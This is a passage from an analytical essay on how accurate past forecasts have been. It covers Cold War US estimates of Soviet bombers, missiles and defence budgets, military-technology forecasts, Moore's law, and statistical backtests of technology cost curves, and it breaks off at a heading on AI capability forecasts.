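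One bomber sighted in 1954 and ten in 1955 give a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Extended to mid-1959, that trend would have produced about 150,000 bombers. The Air Force more sensibly used the sightings to date the start of production, then assumed how quickly the factories would speed up. But it still treated the bombers over Moscow as a sample from a larger fleet.

At a Soviet air display in 1955, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past the reviewing stand in different formations, which made them look like at least 20. Some aircraft in any fleet are always out of service, so analysts assumed there could be up to 40. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the ten were probably the whole fleet.

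In March 1956 the intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast, known as a national intelligence estimate. They put current Soviet strength at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a second type of heavy bomber, and expected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959, a doubling every 13 months. A 1955 estimate, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), had predicted nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. A 1954 forecast, made before the rehearsal sightings, had predicted about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, so the new evidence had made the forecast worse.

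Miscounting explains only part of the error. The inferred fleet of 17 was 1.7 times the true number, if there were only ten, but the forecast of 247 for the end of 1957 was more than 2.5 times the number of Bisons ever built. The rest of the error came from assuming that Soviet leaders wanted a large bomber force. The 1956 estimate stated this assumption openly and warned that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead. The Soviet Union did, but the estimate's forecast for 1959 gave single figures, with no range to allow for that possibility.

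A better count came in July 1956, when the U-2, a new American spy plane, photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. The Air Force had claimed almost 100 Bisons, but there were none at any of the nine, according to a CIA history of the U-2 (1992). Based on this evidence, the White House refused Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers.

The first U-2 photographs covered only nine of the roughly 25 home bases that the 1956 estimate had counted for Soviet long-range bombers. If all the Bisons had been at three of those 25 bases, nine picked at random would have missed them all about a quarter of the time. The photographs alone were therefore weaker proof of a small fleet than they seemed, though later evidence confirmed it. The overestimates continued until the end of 1957. The U-2 was so secret that many analysts could not see its photographs, and some members of Congress suspected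 the White House of lowering the figures to save money.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellites that autumn. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, a disparity known as the "missile gap". *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares the national estimate of February 1960 with the numbers analysts established later.

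| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Even the low end of the range was 35 times too high for mid-1961, and almost four times too high for mid-1963.

The estimators had no count of launchers to extrapolate from, because nobody had yet identified a Soviet ICBM launch site. They could, however, observe test flights. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 flights in total by July 1959, but there had been only 25 by late August. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort. This conclusion was correct and led to lower forecasts, but they were still far too high.

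The estimate's range was also too narrow. The low end assumed the output of one missile factory and the high end the output of two. Soviet leaders decided to deploy hardly any of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and neither end allowed for that possibility. The agencies had taken continued testing of the SS-6 as their best evidence that deployment would follow. Tests showed how development was going, but the number of launchers depended on a separate decision.

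Perfect counts would not have solved the problem either. The Soviet Union had four launchers in mid-1960 and four in mid-1961, so a line through those two counts would have forecast no growth, but a year later there were nearly ten times as many.

### A decade of forecasts that were too low

By the late 1960s, many critics of American defence policy believed that the Pentagon always exaggerated Soviet strength. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this belief against newly declassified figures in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He collected all 51 long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that appeared in the Secretary of Defense's annual statements from 1962 to 1972 and could be checked by mid-1972. Each forecast gave a high and a low figure, and the table uses the midpoint.

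| Soviet force | Forecasts | Midpoint too high | Average forecast total, as share of actual | Average forecast increase, as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% | 47% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% | – |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% | – |

The midpoint was too high only twice in 51 forecasts, and even the high figure exceeded the actual number only nine times.

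The last column of the table is the most useful for a forecaster. A forecast of the total looks better than it is, because much of the total already exists. Suppose a country has 800 launchers built or under construction, and a forecaster expects 200 more when 600 are coming. The forecast total of 1,000 is 71% of the true 1,400, but the forecast increase is only a third of the real one. Wohlstetter therefore left out the launchers that the Soviet Union had already started when each forecast was made. American estimates of how many of those would be finished by a given date were accurate to within 3% on average. By this time, the snapshots of Soviet forces were good, and the errors were in forecasting launchers that had not yet been started.

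Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap, when officials had overestimated Soviet missile numbers, had pushed them towards underestimating. Many officials also believed that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. The Soviet force was near that level in 1964 and 1965, and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, suggested that the Soviet Union would not try to catch up with the United States. Two years later, the Soviet force had reached 570 missiles. Observers then took brief pauses in construction as signs that the build-up was ending, although bad weather or a switch to a new type of missile could explain them.

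The 51 forecasts came from about ten years of statements on four forces, so they were not independent, and one mistaken belief about Soviet aims could have lowered dozens of them. A result this lopsided would almost never happen by chance if the forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, but because they were not, it is better evidence of a single long-lasting error than of 49 separate ones.

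The forecasts also begin in 1962, just after the missile gap, and including those from 1960 would have added several large overestimates. This does not undermine Wohlstetter's argument, since he set out only to refute the claim that the United States *invariably* overestimated. He thought officials sometimes guessed too high and sometimes too low. Even during the missile gap, he noted, they had greatly underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. By 1963 that underestimate roughly offset the overestimate of ICBMs, so the forecast for the combined total was nearly right.

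In the best-known reply, made in 1975, the former defence official Paul C. Warnke argued that the whole contest was senseless, but he did not dispute the numbers. As his grandson recounts in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), he thought a lead in nuclear weapons brought no usable advantage, so the two countries were like apes on a treadmill. Others in the debate disagreed about how to measure nuclear superiority. These arguments do not make the forecasts more accurate, but they do limit how useful the forecasts could be to a government, because even a correct count of launchers would not have shown which side was safer.

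US intelligence then seems to have gone back to overestimating Soviet forces. In the mid-1970s the United States had about 2,200 ICBM warheads and the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year, according to Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). Some intelligence projections had the Soviet force reaching as many as 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. Even if the Soviet Union had started with as many as the United States, adding 500 a year would have brought it to only about 7,200 after ten years, so the highest projections assumed that the pace would more than double. Podvig concluded that the United States had seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force could do.

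A forecaster who knew only the last error would have been misled each time. They would have had reason to lower the forecasts of the 1960s, which were already too low, after the bomber and missile gaps, and to raise those of the 1970s after Wohlstetter's results.

### The CIA doubles the Soviet defence budget

The CIA also estimated what Soviet forces cost. In May 1976 its director, George Bush, told Congress that the Soviet Union had spent 50 to 55 billion roubles on defence in 1975, about twice the agency's earlier figure. The CIA said its estimates of the weapons themselves had been right, but the prices it had used were too low. Soviet arms factories were about half as efficient as it had thought, so the same forces took twice the resources.

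*Business Week*'s *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977) breaks the revision down. The figures below are in billions of roubles for 1975, and those for weapons and construction are each total minus the other three items.

| Spending | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 | 9% |
| Troop pay, food and equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 | 24% |
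| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 | 156% |
| Weapons and construction | 5.5 | 21.0 | 282% |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 | 91% |

If the factories were half as efficient as the CIA had believed, its estimate for weapons should have doubled, but it nearly quadrupled. Critics suspected that the agency had also underestimated how many weapons the Soviet Union was building, or how good they were. They could point to the 1973 Middle East war, when Israel captured Soviet weapons that proved unexpectedly sophisticated. *Business Week* also raised the possibility that the CIA had scaled its estimates up to match a new total. Changed prices plausibly explain much of the revision, but not all of it.

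The effect on the trend was just as large. In the old figures, defence fell from about 12% of Soviet national output in the mid-1950s to about 6% in the mid-1970s. In the new figures, it was 11% to 13% between 1970 and 1975, but the CIA had not yet recalculated the earlier years. Some experts thought the share had risen, from 8% or 9% in 1960 to 14% or 15% in 1975. So the share had halved, stayed level or risen by about two thirds, depending on the estimates used.

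Outside evidence revealed the mistake. Two analysts, one from the CIA and one from the Pentagon's intelligence agency, obtained secret Soviet assessments of Soviet defence costs. These showed that the CIA's total for 1970 was only about half what it should have been. More years of data from the same method could not have revealed this, because every year had the same kind of error.

Growth looked unremarkable once the CIA had recalculated more of the series. *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* puts growth in Soviet defence spending at 4% to 5% a year from 1967 to 1977, with spending a nearly constant share of output. Anyone who compared an old figure for 1970 with a new one for 1975 would have added a false 15% a year to that, three times the actual growth rate.

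The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports that the two agencies later revised their estimates again, moving the start of a slowdown in military spending from 1976 back to 1974. Dating the slowdown took years, even though Soviet military spending was the main subject of intelligence interest. The agencies also now thought that the military's share of output had risen from 12–14% in the early 1970s to 15–17% in the early 1980s.

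### O'Hanlon's 29 technologies

Soviet leaders could change a missile programme with one decision. Sonar and jet engine technology changes more slowly, and new weapons often take 20 years to develop, so a 20-year forecast of technology might be easier than one of missile programmes. This was the premise of Michael O'Hanlon's 2000 book on the future of warfare. Many American defence thinkers then expected a "revolution in military affairs". They often cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, and argued that other military technologies were starting to improve at a similar pace.

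O'Hanlon tested this by dividing military technology into 29 areas, from chemical sensors to armour, and forecasting how far each would advance by 2020. He started with the limits set by physics, read the scientific and engineering literature, and took his first estimates to experts, including some at the major weapons laboratories. He gave each area one of three grades. "Moderate" meant an improvement, in speed or range for example, of a few per cent to a couple of tens of per cent. "High" meant roughly 50% to 100%. "Revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things on the battlefield that they previously could not attempt.

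In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), O'Hanlon graded his own forecasts. This table tallies his grades.

| Forecast in 2000 | Number of areas | Graded moderate in 2018 | Graded high | Graded revolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

He was right about 19 of the 29 areas (66%). Forecasting "moderate" for every area would have been right for 24 (83%). All eight of his "high" forecasts were wrong. Seven of those areas, including biological sensors and laser communications, advanced only moderately, while the eighth, robotics, advanced more than he expected.

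That comparison is a little unfair, because a forecast of "moderate" for everything would have been useless to a planner looking for the next big change. O'Hanlon predicted revolutionary change in two areas, computer hardware and software, and was right about both. Two areas picked at random would both have been among the three revolutionary ones less than 1% of the time. But computers had been improving rapidly for decades, so they were the easiest areas to pick.

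O'Hanlon's most reliable forecasts were about what would not happen. He rejected some enthusiasts' claim that new sensors would make the oceans transparent, because light and radio waves barely penetrate deep water and sonar was already mature. This gave him a physical reason to expect limited progress, which a trend line does not provide. In 2006 a Chinese submarine surfaced about five miles from an American aircraft carrier that had not detected it.

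### What the grades leave out

O'Hanlon identified two main failures. First, he underestimated robotics because he looked at technologies one at a time, whereas drones became useful when small computers, sensors and other parts improved together. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the wars that followed also gave the American military urgent reasons to use drones. Second, he overlooked how vulnerable military forces would become by relying on computers. He thought this might be the most consequential development of the period, but his list of ten regraded areas had no category for it, so a score based on that list leaves it out.

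Broad categories can also hide rapid change. O'Hanlon reports that infrared detectors had become up to 100 times as sensitive in 20 years, measured in pixels per array, which is a doubling about every three years. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about the same factor between 2000 and 2015. He rated change in computer hardware as revolutionary, but change in optical, infrared and ultraviolet sensors as only moderate, because they still could not see through water, soil or metal. Both ratings are defensible, but the scale mixes percentage improvements with effects on the battlefield, so a reader who sees only "moderate" would not know that detectors had improved so much.

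He also graded his own forecasts, two years before the deadline, on a scale he called "subjective and somewhat imprecise". He changed a third of his grades, so he was hardly lenient. Seven of the ten changes, though, were from high to moderate, which supported the book's main argument that there would be no general revolution. An independent judge might have agreed with every change, but without one it is hard to tell how much his view of the debate influenced the individual grades.

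O'Hanlon's next forecast, *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, kept the same method and grades and added ten areas, including offensive cyber operations, artificial intelligence, quantum computing and satellites. He expected faster change than in the previous 20 years and thought it could amount to a true military revolution, driven mainly by computers and robotics, with more countries now able to compete.

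Adding areas fills the gap that cyber weapons had exposed, but it makes the two periods harder to compare. Computers and communications made up 4 of the 29 old areas and make up 8 of the 39 new ones. If these technologies keep changing fastest, the share of areas with rapid change will rise even if no technology speeds up. A fair comparison in 2040 would use only the original 29 areas.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has provided an early test. Both armies have used cheap drones in enormous numbers, which supports O'Hanlon's emphasis on robotics, and both have had to adapt constantly to jamming. But artillery, mines and trenches have remained central. Whether this counts as a revolution depends on which of his definitions one uses. Drones have clearly let soldiers do things they could not attempt before, which meets the standard in his grading scale. But elsewhere in the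 paper he defines revolutionary change as progress that makes old weapons and tactics obsolete, and by that definition the case is much weaker. Two careful judges could therefore agree on all the facts in 2040 and still give robotics different grades.

### Scoring many forecasters at once

One way to avoid self-grading is to have other people judge forecasts by many authors. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti asked experts to use published information to judge forecasts that several authors had made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Kott and Perconti rated the overall accuracy as "respectably high", and argued that such forecasts could help in deciding which long-term research to fund.

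This is encouraging, especially because the judges had not made the forecasts. But O'Hanlon's results show why a high score is hard to interpret by itself. If most technologies change slowly, a forecaster can score well by predicting little change, and almost any outcome will fit a vague enough forecast. To show skill, the forecasts would have to beat a simple rule applied to the same questions, such as "no major change" or "the recent trend continues". The same problem applies to studies of civilian technology forecasts.

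Kott and Perconti also found that forecasts about gathering and processing information differed greatly in accuracy from forecasts about weapons with physical effects, so a single average is a poor guide to either. They wanted forecasting and scoring to become a continuous process, and warned that this would work less well if each group of researchers used its own scoring method. Planners would then face the splice problem again, since accuracy could seem to improve only because the judges had changed.

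### Eight centuries of small arms

Kott and Perconti also studied a much longer record with Nandi Leslie, looking for a regular trend in small arms from about 1200 to the present, a series that runs from bows and crossbows through muskets to assault rifles. They found one, although the record has few data points for its length and the technology changed completely several times. Kott has since applied a similar approach to other direct-fire weapons, which are aimed straight at a visible target.

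A handful of points can give such a regular line largely because the record is long. Suppose the performance of small arms doubles once a century, and a typical weapon is half a doubling above or below the trend. Nine weapons spaced a century apart would then span eight doublings, far more than the scatter. A straight line would account for about 97% of the variation, and the standard error of the growth rate would be about 6% of the rate.

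The same line would be almost useless for a 20-year forecast, despite its excellent fit over eight centuries. In 20 years the trend would add a fifth of a doubling, or about 15%. A typical weapon differs from the trend by a factor of 1.4, so the choice of weapon would matter more than 20 years of progress.

The choice of measure also makes the trend smoother. No single number describes how good a weapon is, so the researchers searched for a combination of properties that would change regularly over time, and called it a "figure of regularity". Such a search will find some apparent regularity even where none exists. If three properties had nothing to do with time, their best-fitting combination would still, on average, account for three eighths of the variation in the dates of nine weapons. That is well short of a close fit, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a trend as regular as theirs,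 but the closeness of their fit still overstates the evidence.

A backtest would show whether the regularity is a property of the weapons or just of the formula. The researchers could choose the combination using only weapons from before, say, 1800, and then check whether later rifles fall on the extended line. Even if they did, the regularity would describe only weapons that armies adopted and historians recorded, and would leave out the failures that a planner in 1800 would also have had to consider.

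## Technology forecasting: extrapolating cost and performance curves

Small arms have only one historical record, so a trend fitted to it is hard to test. Civilian industry has yearly cost records for dozens of products, so researchers can backtest the same forecasting rule many times. Moore's law, the most famous technology forecast, came decades before those tests and was based on five data points.

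### Moore's five points

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) looked at how many components, such as transistors and resistors, a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Too few components waste silicon and packaging, and too many make a defect too likely to ruin the chip. The lowest-cost number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore extended this trend to 1975 to predict 65,000 components per chip.

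EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* traces the points Moore extrapolated to Fairchild products with 1, 7, 18, 34 and 58 components, the first from 1959 and the others from 1962 to 1965. A least-squares line through those counts rises by 0.998 doublings a year and reaches about 64,000 components in 1975. Without the 1959 transistor it reaches about 68,000, so the starting point made little difference to the forecast. But Moore was extending a six-year record by ten years.

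*Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) reports that the most complex chip of 1975 had about 32,000 components, half the number forecast. The count had grown about 550 times, or nine doublings instead of the predicted ten. Moore recalled that he had not expected much precision and had mainly wanted to show that integrated circuits had a future.

Ten years after the original article, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the causes of the growth. Doubling every year since 1959 had produced a 65,000-fold increase. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, mostly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. The 1975 chip, a memory made of charge-coupled devices (CCDs), had almost no wasted surface left, so cleverness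 could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling period to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

The breakdown was more useful than the line, and Moore later regretted not trusting it fully. A 640-fold increase in 16 years is one doubling every 21 months, and he found in 1995 that chips had kept very close to that pace since 1975. He had delayed the slowdown in his forecast by up to five years because he knew that Intel, which he had co-founded, was developing larger CCD memories. But radiation from the packaging corrupted them, they never became products, and growth slowed immediately. If a forecast assumes yearly doubling for five years when the true doubling time is 21 months, it ends up more than four times too high.

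### Luck, a good model or a target

Moore had some reasons to trust his line in 1965. Manufacturers could already make components small enough to fit 250,000 on a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He also argued that neither heat nor defects would be a fundamental obstacle. These points showed that the industry had room to grow, but not how fast it would grow.

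Moore was lucky with the timing, because the gains from clever device and circuit design happened to run out at about the date his forecast ended. If they had run out in 1970, and chips had otherwise grown at the rates in his breakdown, the largest chip of 1975 would have had about a quarter as many components. He could not have predicted from his five data points when those gains would end.

The choice of chips also made the trend look smoother. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, points out that the 1975 chart shows no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that hardly any product of those years had come close to the potential limit. Leaving out such products is reasonable in a chart of what manufacturers could achieve, but forecasters cannot use that chart to test whether the chips manufacturers sold followed the trend. The last point in the 1965 article was a chip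 that Fairchild had not yet released.

Sources disagree, at least about the early years, on whether the industry made the forecast come true by working towards it. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore designed the law as a tool to spur engineers, sell chips and beat competitors, and that he and his associates promoted it and set up the industry's technology roadmaps. Moore told Mollick that he doubted anyone was planning a business around it in 1975. If he was right, a shared target can't explain why the first forecast did so well, but it may explain why progress was so steady later. Mollick found that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

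Revisions also helped the reputation of Moore's law, since people have applied the name to doubling periods of 12, 18 and 24 months. The 1965 forecast seems to have been a sound argument made at a lucky time. Its fame makes it a poor guide to how often extrapolation works, because few people remember the forecasts that failed.

### A random walk for costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the method on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They measured progress by the cost of one unit after inflation, and treated the natural logarithm of that cost as a random walk with drift. The drift $\mu$ is negative when costs fall, and the yearly shock $n_t$ has standard deviation $K$. To forecast $h$ years ahead, they added $h$ times the estimated drift $\hat\mu$, the average of the last $m$ yearly changes, to the latest log cost. The forecast error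 is then

$$\text{error} = h(\mu-\hat\mu) + (\text{sum of the next } h \text{ shocks}).$$

The estimated drift has variance $K^2/m$, as for any random walk, so the first part contributes $h^2K^2/m$. The new shocks contribute $hK^2$. They are independent of the past ones, so the variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var} = K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right).$$

With $m = 3$, which requires four yearly values, the variance is $K^2(1 + 1/3) = 1.33K^2$ one year ahead and $K^2(3 + 9/3) = 6K^2$ three years ahead. The standard deviation therefore rises from $1.15K$ to $2.45K$. The table gives the variance in units of $K^2$.

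| Yearly changes used ($m$) | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 6.0 | 43 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 3.9 | 20 |
| 30 | 1.03 | 3.3 | 13 |

A longer record helps a great deal with a ten-year forecast but hardly improves a one-year forecast, because next year's shock causes most of the one-year error. When the forecast horizon equals the length of the record, uncertainty about the drift and the new shocks contribute equally to the error.

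Two exact snapshots three years apart give the same central forecast as four yearly values. Only the four values allow an estimate of $K$, and that estimate is poor. With $m = 3$, a 95% prediction interval requires a multiplier of 4.3 instead of 1.96. If the estimate of $K$ is 0.1, the 95% interval for a three-year forecast extends a factor of 2.9 either way, compared with 1.6 if $K$ were known to be 0.1. The average squared error, measured in units of the estimated $K$, is infinite for $m = 3$, because four values sometimes lie so close to a line that the estimate is almost zero.

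Under the same model, Moore's five points have yearly shocks of about 0.26 doublings, which gives his forecast for 1975 a 95% range of roughly 3,000 to nearly a million components. If the points' departures from the line were independent measurement errors instead, the range would be about 21,000 to 200,000. The true figure of 32,000 lies inside both ranges, so the forecast's success is weak evidence about which kind of noise was present.

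### The backtest

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical cost records. At each year in a record, they estimated the drift and $K$ from the previous five changes, forecast the cost in every later year up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated $K$ to pool errors from steady and erratic technologies.

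The errors grew with the horizon in much the way that $h + h^2/m$ predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One likely reason is that the shocks are correlated, so that an unusually good year tends to lead to another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by carrying part of each year's shock $v_t$ into the next:

$$n_t = v_t + \theta v_{t-1}.$$

The variance of the forecast error becomes

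$$\frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[-2\theta + \left(1+\frac{2(m-1)\theta}{m}+\theta^2\right)\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right)\right].$$

With $\theta = 0$ this is the original formula. The value $\theta = 0.63$ matched the errors best. For $m = 3$, this value leaves the one-year variance almost unchanged at $1.2K^2$ but raises the three-year variance from $6K^2$ to $8.7K^2$.

With this correction, the predicted errors matched the real ones well for forecasts three to 20 years ahead. At one and two years, the real errors were somewhat larger than predicted, a difference that chance could only just explain. The predicted distribution of errors also matched the real one, so the model gave a fair idea of how often large misses occur. Beyond 11 years, costs seemed to fall more slowly than forecast, though few records were long enough to check.

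The researchers chose $\theta$ to fit these errors, so the match is less impressive than if they had fixed it beforehand. Estimating $\theta$ separately for each technology gave an average of only about 0.25, a value that the test of the error distribution rejected. The larger fitted value may therefore compensate for other faults in the model, such as not allowing for changes in the drift. Still, a single adjustable parameter could easily have failed to fit the errors at 20 horizons at once.

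Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond increased $m$ from 4 to 16, so older data helped even though some of the trends had changed. The correlation is mainly useful for making the intervals wide enough, since using it to adjust the forecasts themselves reduced the errors by only a few per cent.

They also found that costs are noisier for faster-improving technologies. On average, $K$ was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. A forecaster with only two snapshots can't measure $K$ directly but can estimate it from this relation. If a cost halved in five years, $K$ is about 0.125. The central forecast for the next five years is another halving, but with $\theta = 0.63$ the 95% interval runs from 19% to 135% of today's cost, and there is about a 9% chance that the cost will rise.

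### Time or experience

An older theory explains falling costs by production instead of the calendar. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This is an experience curve:

$$\text{cost} = B\,x^{-w},$$

where $x$ is everything produced so far and $w$ sets how steeply the cost falls. The theory implies that a government or company could make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, whereas a trend in time gives no such advice.

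*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested six such formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and the time-based version of Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the laws, so choosing the best law helped only a little, and a forecast for a particular product could still be badly wrong.

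The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production $x$ grows at rate $g$ and cost falls at rate $r$, then $x$ is proportional to $e^{gt}$ and cost to $e^{-rt}$. Eliminating $t$ gives Wright's law with $w = r/g$. For example, if solar panel production doubles every three years and log cost falls by 0.10 a year, then $w$ is 0.43 and each doubling of production cuts the cost by 26%. Both laws give the same forecast until growth in production changes. If production started doubling every 18 months, the cost after ten years would be 14% of today's under Wright's law and 37% under the time trend.

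*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between the two forecasts is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

An experience curve also requires a forecast of production. *From Sputnik to Starship* applies one to rockets and projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. This assumes that payload keeps growing at its 2010–2025 average of 13.3% a year. The starting year matters because a statistical test suggests that costs began falling faster with experience around 2010. Forecasters must also decide whose experience counts. *The structure of technological learning* shows that for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, equally defensible answers give materially different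 costs even with the same learning rate. Suppose two designs have each sold one million units and one of them sells another million. With the $w$ of 0.43 from the solar example, that design's cost falls by 26% if it learns only from its own sales, but by 16% if the two designs share all their experience.

### Experts against models

Instead of extrapolating a trend, forecasters usually ask specialists for a best estimate and a range. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared such estimates with time-based and experience-based models for six energy technologies. They generated the models' forecasts from data available at various past dates and checked both sets of forecasts against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central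 forecasts were closer overall.

Part of the experts' problem was overconfidence. Their ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models'. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier reviews that also found overconfidence, with true values too often falling outside experts' ranges.

In Meng and colleagues' comparison, all the methods underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Because the same changes affected all six technologies, the comparison provides much less evidence than six independent tests would. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the researchers caution that they studied one period and a correlated group of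 technologies.

Cost forecasts have erred in both directions. Forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, according to Farmer and Lafond. For solar panels and batteries, *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections are still too pessimistic. Lowering every cost forecast to correct for the solar error would have made the nuclear forecasts worse.

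Specialists may do better when asked about a technology's design. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a design is and how much it needs customising for each site. They then used the record of similar technologies to convert the answers into a likely learning rate. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. This is a lenient test, since a wide enough range will always overlap, but the method can be used to forecast technologies too new to have a trend.

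### Forecasts of events

Many technology forecasts predict an event, such as the arrival of a new product, instead of a cost. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of such forecasts affected their accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect: forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they had shorter time horizons. The predicted events were as likely to happen early as late.

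Expert methods nevertheless produced the most forecasts that came true, regardless of timing. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. That is plausible, but the experts may also have chosen events that were more likely to happen.

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel grade the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the computing and communications forecasts were correct, while no other field did better than 50%.

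Andy Hines, another futurist, graded the same list and found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% were close. The score could therefore be about a half or about three quarters, depending on whether near misses count. Either score is low for events the authors had called very likely.

Computing's lead could be partly chance, because Albright compared nine fields and one of them had to come first. But Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, and could not explain why from their data. One possible reason, based on Farmer and Lafond's figures, is that fast progress can make it easier to predict when a technology will reach a given cost, even though its cost at a given date is harder to predict. The log cost of a transistor fell by 0.50 a year with shocks of 0.24, while that of solar panels fell by 0.10 with shocks of 0.15. For a ten-year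 forecast from ten years of data, the original formula gives a typical error of a factor of 2.9 for transistors and 2.0 for solar panels. At those rates of decline, the errors amount to about two years of progress for transistors and nearly seven for solar panels.

### The technologies that are missing

These backtests cover technologies that lasted long enough to leave a record. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of cost and production data with no gaps. Intel's larger CCD memories looked promising in 1975 but never reached the market, so they could not have met that standard.

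Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, because the costs of these 13 showed no statistically significant fall. Some of them may have been improving too slowly to detect, so 13 in 66 is not a reliable estimate of how many technologies stall. The bigger problem is that the researchers applied this test to each complete record, and a forecaster in the middle of a record would not have known whether the technology would pass. A technology that improved for ten years and then became more expensive for another ten could fail the test, and the study would then leave out its failed forecasts.

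The researchers repeated the backtest with random halves of their 53 technologies and got similar results. This shows that no small group of technologies was responsible for the findings, but every half came from technologies that had already passed the test.

Selection also affects the link between speed and noise. The test removes technologies whose shocks are large relative to their progress, so the relation probably gives too small a $K$ for a technology whose future is unknown. It implies a $K$ of 0.02 for a product with no trend, but $K$ was 0.07 for crude oil and 0.22 for nuclear electricity, whose cost was rising.

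Of the 53 technologies, 39 were chemicals or metals, and many of their records came from a book published in 1972. Those records end just before the 1973 oil crisis, which sharply raised the cost of making many chemicals. Forecasts that extended into the crisis would have been a much harder test of the method.

A fairer test would choose its technologies at the start and follow all of them, including any that companies later abandoned. Kahn and Wiener's list comes closer to this than either database because they wrote it before anyone knew which innovations would succeed. The two success rates are not directly comparable, since Kahn and Wiener were predicting whether things would happen at all rather than extending a cost curve. But like them, a forecaster working with a new technology does not yet know whether it will succeed, or last long enough to be included in a database like Nagy's.

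## Which practices carry over to AI capability trends

Since 2021, several groups have published dated, numerical forecasts of AI measures, and many of the dates have passed. Forecasters can use this record to test the habits of defence planners and cost modellers.

### How forecasts of AI have fared

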